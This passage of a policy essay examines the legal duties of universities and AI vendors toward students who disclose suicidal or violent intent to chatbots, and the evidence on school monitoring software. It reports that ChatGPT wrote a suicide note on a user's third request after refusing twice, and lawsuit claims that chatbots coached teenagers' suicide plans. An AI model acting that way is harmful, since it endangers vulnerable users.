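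The words "should determine" concern how well a professional judges a patient who is already in treatment. The court did not ask therapists to search for threats elsewhere, and it did not have to apply the "should determine" standard, because the psychologist had predicted the killing. California's legislature later narrowed the rule. Under California Civil Code section 43.92, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police.

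A campus counsellor who hears such a threat in a session therefore has a clear duty, but a university or vendor does not become a student's therapist merely because the student confides in a chatbot. A plaintiff could argue that a chatbot behaving like a therapist creates the same relationship, but that would extend the 1976 ruling a long way.

### Universities and their students

Damon Thompson, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), began complaining in late 2008 that other students were insulting him. Over the next year he told staff that he heard voices through the walls and had thought about hurting people. Campus police took him for a psychiatric examination, and a team that advises on students who cause concern discussed him every week. In October 2009 a teaching assistant reported another outburst in a chemistry laboratory. Two days later, while staff were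 still trying to arrange a meeting about him, Thompson stabbed Katherine Rosen, a classmate, in the same laboratory. She survived and sued.

In *The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities must use reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence during curricular activities. The court reasoned that students depend on the university for a safe classroom and that the university has more power to make it safe. The duty doesn't extend to parts of student life that the university cannot control. When the case returned to the California Court of Appeal, the university failed to stop the lawsuit, except as it concerned one campus psychologist (*Regents of the Univ. of Cal. v. Superior Court*, 2018).

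Suppose a student tells ChatGPT Edu that he will attack his laboratory partner in Thursday's class. Under the UCLA ruling, the university owes the partner a duty of care because the attack would happen in class. If he threatens to attack a flatmate off campus, the university probably owes the flatmate no such duty. Even in the first case, the partner would have to show that reasonable care included looking at the chat. UCLA had received months of warnings from professors, residence staff and clinicians, so the ruling gives little guidance about a university that has received none.

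At an earlier stage of the UCLA case, *Missing the Mark on Duty, Again* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2015) argued that the real issue was whether the university had breached its duty, which is a question for a jury. A dispute about unread chats would probably turn on the same issue. The university would tell the jurors that it had promised students privacy and could not have read millions of messages. A plaintiff in Rosen's position would reply that the university needed to read only one. Jurors might find the plaintiff's argument more persuasive because they would already know the outcome.

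The UCLA case concerned violence against others. The most important ruling on suicide comes from Massachusetts. Han Duy Nguyen, a 25-year-old doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), died by suicide in 2009, moments after a professor reprimanded him by telephone. Mondaq's *Massachusetts high court provides guidance on responding to suicidal students* explains that the state's highest court started from the general rule that nobody has a duty to prevent another person's suicide. *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018) made an exception for universities that have actual knowledge either that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or that the student has stated plans or intentions to die by suicide.

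A university with that knowledge must start its suicide-prevention protocol. If it has none, it must contact officials who can help the student get clinical care, and if the student refuses care, it must notify the student's emergency contact. The duty is to take reasonable measures "under the circumstances", according to the law firm Mintz (2018). That standard should allow the university to call somebody else if the emergency contact is a hostile parent.

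MIT was not liable. According to the legal database Midpage, Nguyen told a campus psychologist in 2007 that he had attempted suicide in 2002 and 2005, but denied any current intention. He mostly saw clinicians outside MIT. One professor had warned colleagues that they might have blood on their hands if they treated him harshly, but neither of the professors the family sued knew of a plan. The court did not expect staff without clinical training to infer a plan that a student had not stated.

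The California ruling requires a university to guard against foreseeable violence in class, while the Massachusetts ruling requires it to respond to a suicide risk that it actually knows about. Neither ruling binds courts in other states. Troutman's *Dissecting the Massachusetts Ruling Recognizing a Duty for Higher Education Institutions* notes that several earlier decisions had recognised no duty to prevent suicide, and the Federalist Society's *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018) criticises California for expanding liability ahead of other states.

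### Whether an unread log or a flag counts as knowledge

A student who types "I am going to kill myself on Friday" into ChatGPT Edu has stated a plan, and the message is stored on a server that the university can search. Neither ruling settles whether the university then knows about the plan. The table gives the most likely answers, but no court has tested them.

| What the university has | Actual knowledge of a stated plan (Massachusetts) | Foreseeable violence in class (California) |
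|---|---|---|
| A stored chat that nobody has opened | Probably not | Weak evidence, unless staff had other warnings |
| A flag that only the vendor's software holds | Probably not, unless the vendor's knowledge counts as the university's | Weak evidence |
| A flag in a campus inbox that nobody has opened | Uncertain | Fairly strong evidence |
| A label that a counsellor has read | Arguable | Strong evidence |
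| The student's own words, read by staff | Yes | Strong evidence |

The argument against treating an unread log as knowledge is that "actual" knowledge normally means that some person is aware of the fact. The Massachusetts court chose that standard partly to avoid asking universities to supervise every part of adult students' lives. If storing a message counted as knowing what it says, a university would "know" the contents of every email on its servers.

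An unopened flag is a harder case because the university installed the system to receive such warnings. Section 1-202 of the American Uniform Commercial Code addresses a similar problem. It treats an organisation as having notice of information from the time due diligence would have brought it to the right employee, so a company can't avoid notice by leaving a letter in the post room. The rule applies to business transactions, not to suicide, but a court could easily find the reasoning attractive.

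A counsellor who reads the label "self-harm, high" may still not know that the student has stated a plan. With the illustrative classifier used earlier, the label means there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the student is at risk. That chance makes harm foreseeable, and a phone call takes little effort. If nobody calls, a university that receives flags should expect a court to ask why.

A university's privacy arguments could also weaken its defence. It may justify sharing student records with a vendor such as OpenAI under FERPA by saying that the vendor acts as a school official under its direct control. A grieving family could argue that this makes the vendor the university's agent, and that the law often treats what an agent learns in its work as known to whoever it works for. The university would have to explain why the vendor acts on its behalf when storing conversations but not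 when flagging them.

### The vendor's own flags in the Raine lawsuit

The Raine family's lawsuit makes a similar argument about a vendor. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam Raine's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. According to the complaint, 377 messages were flagged in total, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

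The family argues that OpenAI built software to recognise this danger, that the software flagged it repeatedly in one account, and that the company could have acted. OpenAI could answer that a score in a database doesn't mean any employee knew of the danger. That answer is fairly good for a single flag, which is likely to be false, but much weaker for hundreds of flags on one account over several months. A company that collects them could at least program its system to detect the increase.

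OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in its formal response that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described years of earlier suicidal thoughts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards worked, but they may also help the family, because ChatGPT had presumably detected that he might need help each time it made one.

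The family can win some claims without proving what OpenAI knew. Under strict product liability, they can argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. That theory depends on the product's design, so OpenAI could not defeat it by switching off its flags. The flags matter more to negligence claims, where the family has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm.

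In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge could take over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The court does not appear to have ruled on the argument about flags since then. Five of the first eight cases concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and four rely partly on the claim that OpenAI broke a statute (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

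Raine used a personal account, so a lawsuit from North Carolina is closer to the position of schools and universities. A couple there allege that Google negligently released a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on school-issued laptops and that the chatbot "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plan, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. They are suing the vendor, but the same facts would raise questions about what the school knew when it handed out the laptops.

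Universities could face claims of their own. Laura Arango, a lawyer who has litigated product-liability cases, told Mashable that a court would consider whether the university had paid for the best version of the chatbot, added safety restrictions and warned students about the risks. Promoting the chatbot for student wellbeing could increase the university's liability. CSU's warnings not to rely on ChatGPT for mental-health advice therefore protect the university as well as its students.

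### Child sexual abuse material

American law on child sexual abuse material separates the duty to report from the duty to monitor more clearly than any of these cases. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that obtains actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex. A large provider can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report. But the same section states that providers don't have to monitor users or search for offences.

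Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and if the law forced companies to search, courts might treat them as the government's agents and exclude the evidence they found. Prosecutors could then lose cases that depend on that evidence.

The section would usually not apply to a student who writes that a relative beat her as a child. State laws on child abuse are broader. In California, for example, a teacher who learns of suspected child abuse through work must report it. A classifier has no such duty, but the first staff member to read its flag may have to report the suspected abuse to the authorities. A school therefore can't promise a 15-year-old that she will decide what happens after she tells the chatbot about abuse by her father.

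### The incentive not to look

A law that bases liability on knowledge of a danger can reward an institution for remaining ignorant. Suppose one university runs a self-harm classifier and its staff miss a flag over a holiday weekend, while another university deletes every message. If a student dies at each, only the first has a record of its failure for a lawyer to find. A cautious university lawyer might well advise against buying the classifier.

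Early internet companies had the same problem. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material that it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held CompuServe's competitor Prodigy to a publisher's liability, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

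The reporting figures for child abuse give the objection some support. In 2023, under the same law, Facebook sent the American clearinghouse more than 17 million reports and Apple sent 267. People share more with strangers on Facebook than on Apple's products, but Apple also searched much less. The figures also show that a company may search on a huge scale without a duty to, because it wants to protect its users or its reputation.

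Courts can punish deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule would help if a roommate told the dean that a student had typed a suicide plan and the dean refused to read the conversation. It wouldn't help much without such a specific warning, because a university with 40,000 users can be almost certain that somebody is writing about suicide without suspecting any particular student.

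Courts could instead ask what the university should have known. That would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but it could push universities into reading everything, since no one could say in advance how much searching was enough. The UCLA judges recalled an earlier case in which a court rejected a duty to prevent alcohol-related crimes because it would require "onerous conditions on the freedom and privacy of resident students". Reading students' private chats would be at least as intrusive.

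A legislature could also protect institutions that look for danger and respond sensibly. California's therapist statute does something similar by specifying which warnings meet the duty. A law for universities could specify that a university is not liable over a flag if a trained person contacts the student within a set time and records what happened. This seems the most promising reply, because it would make running a classifier legally safer without forcing every campus to run one. The law would need a demanding minimum standard, or universities would adopt the cheapest protocol that protected them in court.

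An institution that does look for danger also has to be careful what it tells students. In the MIT case, the family argued that the university had taken on a duty by offering Nguyen help, but lost because he had declined the services and had not relied on them to his detriment. A student who knows that "the university monitors chats for signs of crisis" might rely on that monitoring, and so might her friends, who could then decide not to call anyone.

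### Crisis protocols in California and New York

Requiring detection is the most direct way to stop rewarding ignorance. Two American states have done this for companion chatbots, which are designed to give users something like a relationship.

California enacted SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they issued, without including personal information. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

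New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires an operator to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither law requires the operator to tell a relative, a counsellor or the police, so a helpline banner is the main response they require.

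It is doubtful whether either law covers a general chatbot that a university supplies. California's broad definition includes systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT arguably does all of this. When Mashable posed as a lonely first-year student waiting for a counselling appointment, the free version offered to "just keep talking for a bit". The law exempts chatbots that people use only for purposes such as productivity, research or technical help. The word "only" makes that exemption hard to claim for a tool that a quarter of students may use for emotional support.

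Even if ChatGPT Edu is a companion chatbot, it is unclear who counts as its operator. California defines an operator as a person who makes the platform available to a user in the state. That describes OpenAI and arguably CSU, although a state university could argue that the legislature did not mean to include public bodies. The safest course for a campus is to have the vendor promise in the contract to meet the law's requirements for Edu accounts.

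New York's definition is narrower. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems that the company designs and markets mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A university chatbot that answers questions about coursework would almost certainly fall outside the definition. ChatGPT Edu probably would too, but OpenAI's marketing weakens that case because, according to Mashable, its sample prompts for students include journaling exercises for managing anxiety.

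### Threats to other people

The California and New York crisis protocols concern users who may harm themselves, so they would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge user to anyone. *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports that the Canadian federal government raised concerns with OpenAI after the shooting, and that the company promised further steps to address them. A company can withdraw such a promise or interpret it narrowly, which is a strong argument for a statute.

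A statute on threats would be harder to write than the one on child abuse images, because reviewers have to predict what a user will do. If the law fined companies for missing a real threat but not for reporting a harmless one, they would report almost everything, and the police could not visit everyone reported.

The narrower California rule for therapists would be a better model. Under a similar rule, a company would have to report only when a trained reviewer had read a serious threat against a person or place that the police could identify. This would limit false reports and make it clear to reviewers when to report. But it might not have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge user, since OpenAI's reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. It would also again give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, which a legislature could address by setting a minimum standard for review.

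### Schools in England

English schools come much closer to having a duty to monitor. The statutory guidance *Keeping Children Safe in Education* tells schools to filter and monitor what pupils do online, and every school must have a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff responsible for child protection. The Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and revised them in January 2026, renaming them standards. The department expects products for pupils to log prompts and answers, and to alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful content or appears to disclose abuse. The revision added standards on mental health, including that products should detect signs of distress and direct the pupil to human help.

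The standards have force because schools have to take the safeguarding guidance seriously and can refuse to buy products that would prevent them from following it. An English school would find it very hard to justify using a chatbot whose conversations staff could never see. The standards are not a statute, though, and a vendor doesn't break the law merely by selling a product that falls short of them.

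Under the guidance, staff should also never promise a child that they will keep a report of abuse secret. A confidentiality pledge like those American universities make would conflict with this rule. If a 15-year-old tells her school's chatbot that her father beats her, the system should alert the safeguarding lead, who can speak to her and contact the local authority's children's services without telling her father first.

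This works better in a school than it would in a university, partly because of scale. In a school of 1,000 pupils, the illustrative classifier would produce about 11 flags a week, only one or two of them true. One safeguarding lead could follow up all of them and would often already know the pupil. Pupils are also mostly children, and the school takes on some of a parent's responsibility for them during the day. The guidance doesn't extend to universities, whose students are nearly all adults. McMinn and McIntosh (2025) argue in *While we worry about plagiarism, AI coaches suicide* that universities should still widen their duty of care to cover students' emotional use of AI. They propose better teaching about AI, ways to detect risky use, and pastoral protocols for dealing with it. No English or American statute yet requires a university to do this for adult students.

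## Whether monitoring deters people from seeking help

English schools are expected to monitor what pupils type, while many American universities promise not to look. If users typed the same things either way, the schools would obviously catch more danger. Supporters of strict confidentiality believe that users don't, and their argument has three premises:

1. Some people disclose a danger only if they believe that nobody they know will learn of it.
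2. If these people know about monitoring, they stay silent or move to a tool that nobody monitors.
3. The help lost in this way outweighs the help that monitoring brings.

Most of the evidence comes from doctors' offices and secondary schools, which faced the problem long before universities gave out chatbots.

### Whether people need a promise of secrecy before they confide

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) tested this directly with 562 pupils at three Californian high schools. Each pupil listened to one of three randomly assigned recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

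Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The effect on future visits was larger, with 67% willing to see the doctor again, compared with 53%. A promise of confidentiality made some pupils more willing to talk, but it changed the answers of only seven or eight in every 100, and more than half were still unwilling. The pupils were also imagining a visit to a fictional doctor, and a suicidal pupil may care much more about secrecy, or much less.

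An earlier survey of 1,295 pupils, *Confidentiality in health care* (Cheng and colleagues, 1993), found that 25% would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Among pupils with a regular doctor or clinic, 86% would go there about a physical illness, but only 57% would go with private questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs. The survey also found that 68% of pupils had concerns about privacy at school health centres. A university chatbot is similar to a school health centre in that the institution that provides it also grades and disciplines its users.

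The people with the most to disclose may also be the most worried about privacy. In *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?* (2025), 46% of pupils had at least one concern about privacy, confidentiality or the use of their data, even though the survey could not identify them. Of these pupils, 29% (about 13% of all pupils) said the concern had made their answers less accurate. Pupils with concerns also reported more mental illness and adversity than the others. The average effect that Ford and colleagues measured could therefore understate how much confidentiality matters to pupils in danger.

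People confide in chatbots for several reasons, which complicates the question of deterrence. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Chatterjee that many people feel they would be a burden to others, and that a chatbot is free, always available and doesn't judge. In WBHM's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health*, an NPR reporter described going to a chatbot before a human therapist for fear that the therapist would prescribe "five sessions a week". That reporter was worried about overreaction rather than disclosure, so a counsellor who receives a safety signal could keep it secret and still put off a user like this by phoning.

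About a quarter of respondents to the Bath survey had used AI for mental health support, but that figure doesn't measure how many would have stopped if they had expected such a call.

### Whether monitoring makes people fall silent

About 1,500 American school districts, with roughly six million pupils, use monitoring software called Gaggle, according to an Associated Press and Seattle Times investigation that The Hechinger Report published in March 2025. Gaggle scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts and laptops at all hours. Its employees look at a screenshot of anything alarming and alert the school if it might be serious. If the danger seems imminent, they phone the school, and in rare cases where nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the pupil.

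GoGuardian says its competing product, Beacon, covers email, documents and, more recently, pupils' use of AI. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, in which 88% of teachers said their school monitored pupils' online activity, but only 45% of parents said so.

Many pupils say that monitoring makes them hold back. In CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), six in ten pupils who knew their school used monitoring software agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because of it, and 80% were more careful about what they searched for. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), about half of pupils were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew about the monitoring, as were more than six in ten pupils with a learning difference or physical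 disability.

These figures don't concern suicidal thoughts in particular, so they are less alarming than they look. A pupil who has stopped insulting teachers by email, as his school would want, would also agree that monitoring makes him hold back. But some of this self-censorship does harm. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Oklahoma, told the reporters she was "too scared to be curious" after she found out about Gaggle. She stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

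Other pupils move to places that aren't monitored. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, said that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that pupils "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". Laird and colleagues found that 62% of pupils at schools with web filters had worked around the filters.

Yet many pupils still write about their troubles when they are monitored. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave the reporters almost 3,500 unredacted documents from monitored accounts, in which pupils wrote about depression, suicide, addiction and eating disorders. Some contained role-play with AI chatbots. Gaggle had flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide.

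It is harder to tell how many of those pupils knew that the school was watching. Parents told the reporters that their schools had either not mentioned the software or buried it in long technology forms, according to Newsday. Monitoring can't deter someone who doesn't know about it, so a school that never explains its software will probably collect more disclosures than one that does. A university that announces its monitoring probably won't get results like Vancouver's.

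A few pupils even use the monitoring to ask for help. A former superintendent of the Highline district, near Seattle, described a middle-school pupil, possibly a trafficking victim, who used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing that one of them was reading.

Some people can move to a private tool more easily than others. Elizabeth Laird of CDT pointed out, in Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), that a pupil with her own device "can essentially afford" to keep her messages private. A pupil with only a school laptop has to write on a monitored device or not write at all. Most university students can switch easily.

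A student who switches from ChatGPT Edu to a personal account isn't necessarily harder to help, because she can name a trusted contact there. If she switches to a model running on her own laptop, nobody will be alerted.

### What school monitoring has caught

Figures from The Hechinger Report and from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) show that school districts count and handle alerts very differently.

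| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 caused by homework |
| Vancouver, Washington | One year | Alerts on nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of enrolment | Many were serious and many were false alarms |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations |
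| Owasso, Oklahoma | One school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |

Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so it had about one alert a year for every 800 of them, while Vancouver had alerts on one pupil in ten. Vancouver's pupils can't be 80 times as troubled, so the districts must have chosen different settings or counted different things. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate a general false-alarm rate.

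Lawrence comes closest to providing one. At least a third of its alerts had some basis, and officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" meant 50 in those ten months, one alert in 24 would have been an emergency. A school might reasonably accept that many false alarms if each one led only to a friendly conversation. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, welcomes even the mistaken alerts as a chance to meet pupils she doesn't know.

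A mistaken alert can lead to an arrest. In August 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee made an offensive joke to friends in a chat on her school account. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. That law arguably did more damage than the software, because it left the school no time to ask the girl what she meant. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

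Even a correct alert can harm a pupil. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. The documents from Vancouver may have outed at least six pupils to school staff. In CDT's 2022 survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ pupils said monitoring had outed them or another pupil, compared with 9% of other pupils. Many pupils can report the same well-known case, so the share of pupils who were outed is probably much lower.

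CDT also found that discipline was more common than counselling. Of teachers at schools with monitoring, 78% said the software had flagged pupils for disciplinary action, and 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor or similar adult. Pupils at such schools have good reason to keep quiet. A university that sent flags only to its counselling centre might deter fewer people, so CDT's figures may overstate how many would keep quiet there. Schools may also have become gentler, since Laird and colleagues report less police involvement and less round-the-clock monitoring than in 2022.

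### Whether school monitoring prevents suicide

Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) claims that the company saved 1,088 pupils' lives in a single school year, in which it made 26,855 emergency phone calls. EFF says that an earlier total rested on "shaky metrics" that the company had designed itself. The newer total is hard to believe, because it implies that about 18 in every 100,000 of Gaggle's six million pupils would have died that year without the software. The suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 19 is roughly 10 per 100,000, and the rate for younger pupils is much lower. Gaggle is probably counting many pupils who were in distress but would have survived anyway.

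*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with school staff, parents and advocates. Staff described monitoring that had identified pupils at serious risk whom they believed nothing else would have identified. RAND concluded that monitoring could be one useful way for schools to prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive, a trade publication. But the researchers found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no study that had comprehensively examined the effect on suicide prevention.

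*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (2025) reports the most encouraging numbers. It compared 65 American counties where schools had used Beacon over a sustained period with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, even after adjustment for population and region. GoGuardian (2025) cites the result as part of Beacon's "proven track record".

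That is too strong, because the study provides little evidence about cause, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Schools chose whether to buy Beacon, and those that did may also have hired counsellors or reopened sooner after lockdown. Counties that tried the software and gave it up don't count as sustained users, which may have removed some failures from the comparison. The size of the difference is also suspicious. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people, it would have had to prevent more than half of their suicides to produce a 26% difference on its own.

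Evidence from individual districts is even weaker. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and then had none for four years, which the company credits to its work. Small districts tend to buy such software after an unusually bad period. If Neosho's long-term average were one suicide every two years, it would have about a one-in-seven chance of going four years without any, even without Beacon.

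Owasso's record shows that somebody has to act on the alerts. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at its high school, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Federal investigators found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, makes the general point that more alerts won't prevent suicide in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

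### How much silence would cancel the benefit

Even without good evidence on outcomes, a university can work out how many students monitoring could deter from confiding before it did more harm than good. Suppose 60 students at risk would confide in a fully confidential chatbot, and its reply alone would lead six of them (10%) to get help from a person.

Now suppose the university announces that a classifier will alert a counsellor, and half of the 60 stop writing. Of the 30 who still write, three get help because of the chatbot's reply. The classifier flags 27 of the 30, and if a third of the counsellor's calls succeed, nine get help that way. About 12 students then get help in total, twice as many as under confidentiality. But if only one call in ten succeeds, the total is slightly lower than the six helped under confidentiality.

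More generally, let h be the share of students whom the reply alone helps, c the share whom the classifier catches, and r the share of calls that succeed. Monitoring helps more students than no monitoring as long as the share who fall silent is below cr / (h + cr). In the table, c is 90%.

| Students helped by the reply alone | Calls that succeed | Share who could fall silent before monitoring helps fewer |
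|---|---|---|
| 10% | One in three | 75% |
| 10% | One in ten | 47% |
| 30% | One in three | 50% |
| 30% | One in ten | 23% |

All these rates are invented, and the formula slightly favours monitoring because it counts a student twice if both the reply and the call would have helped. It also leaves out students harmed by a false alarm or by being outed, and those who start avoiding the counselling centre as well as the chatbot. Still, it suggests that the third premise is true only under certain conditions. A university with skilled counsellors on call could lose half of its disclosures and still help more people, while one that sends a form email or the police might easily help fewer.

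The formula also assumes that a student who stops confiding in the chatbot confides in nobody else. Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide, thinks such a student might confide in someone else.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the cost of a secret

Rottenberg had left a job as a health policy analyst in Washington. In the autumn of 2024, anxious and having trouble sleeping, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her family was well prepared to help, since her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has suffered from it himself. Her parents helped her find a therapist and took her to doctors. They hugged her in the mornings, not realising that she had been spending hours talking to ChatGPT.

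She had told it to act as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt from Reddit. Over several months she asked it about medication, sleep and morning routines, and told it that she was having suicidal thoughts. It praised her courage and advised her to see a therapist, make a safety plan and call 988. It refused twice to write her a suicide note, but wrote one the third time she asked. She died in February 2025. Months later her best friend found the conversation, which was nearly 1,800 pages long.

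Reiley's daughter eventually told her parents that she was suicidal, but according to Chatterjee, nobody close to her knew how bad things had become. Reiley believes that without the chatbot there would have been "more spillover into her relationships with real people", and that her daughter might still be alive.

This is a strong objection to strict confidentiality. Supporters of confidentiality value a disclosure because it might lead to help, but Rottenberg confided in a chatbot, which could not go to her in person. Telling a chatbot may also relieve enough of the pressure that a person tells nobody else. If so, a student who avoids the chatbot because it is monitored might talk to her mother instead, and supporters of confidentiality would be counting a gain as a loss.

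Nobody can know whether that would have happened here. Reiley says her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart, and Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts even from a therapist, who would normally have kept them confidential. If ChatGPT had warned her that it might alert somebody, she might have hidden them from it too. Her case is therefore good evidence that some people will confide only in a listener who tells nobody, and that doing so can do nothing to help them.

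The chatbot could have responded better in some ways without anyone reading the conversation. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. It could have asked her why, told her how many people have felt the same and recovered, and helped her write the first two sentences of a message to her father.

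The log is also good evidence for a narrow exception to confidentiality. An alert could require both an explicit request, such as one for a suicide note, and a long history of suicidal thoughts. Novelists sometimes ask a chatbot for a suicide note, but few will have spent months asking it about their own antidepressants, so almost everyone's conversations would stay private. Rottenberg used a personal account, which no university's pledge covered. But a student using a campus account could die in the same way under a pledge as strict as San Diego State's.

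### Telling users about the limits

Therapists usually explain at the start that they will keep what a client says private, except in certain cases such as a serious danger to life. The experiment by Ford and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much disclosing such exceptions deters people from seeking help. When the fictional doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions, 62% of pupils were willing to return, compared with 72% after an unconditional promise and 53% of those who heard no promise. The promise with exceptions therefore raised willingness to return about half as much as the unconditional one.

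The unconditional promise looks better only because the pupils never saw the doctor break it. In Durham, a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, unaware that the district was testing Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to something private that one pupil had written. Glenn Thompson, a classmate, told the school board that the pupil was "blindsided", and later called the secret monitoring "a horrible breach of security and trust". The incident contributed to the board's decision to stop using Gaggle in 2023, which it made partly because it feared damaging relationships between pupils and adults.

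No university can truthfully promise students unconditional privacy, since a court can order it to hand over conversations. It can state the exceptions now or let students discover them later, probably from a news story about someone else's chat. Stating them will deter some students from seeking help, but letting students discover them could deter far more, including those who would have accepted the exceptions if the university had been open.

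The wording of the university's notice probably matters a great deal. *A Matter of Trust* (2024), a paper on therapy with minors, reports that young patients tend to know that confidentiality has limits but not which topics a doctor may pass on to their parents. Even a brief conversation about confidentiality seems to make them more willing to disclose. The research reviewed in *Adolescents' Experiences of Participating in Sensitive Research* found that fear of researchers passing on information made young people reluctant to disclose, and that a full explanation of the procedure helped.

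"We may share information where necessary for safety" would therefore be a poor notice, because a student could imagine anything from a kind phone call to a visit from the police. A better one might read: "Staff do not read your chats. If our software detects a serious risk of suicide, it sends your name, but nothing you wrote, to the on-call counsellor. The counsellor will phone you before contacting anyone else, unless your life is in immediate danger." This also addresses the fear of an overreaction, which a promise about secrecy alone would not. However, the university must be able to follow this procedure at any hour, or it will break this promise too.

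A chatbot can also repeat the notice when it detects a possible risk. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools that checks every message for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. When it detects one, it tells the pupil that it is concerned about serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says yes and confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks about the severity, gives a crisis line number, helps with a safety plan and alerts school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check.

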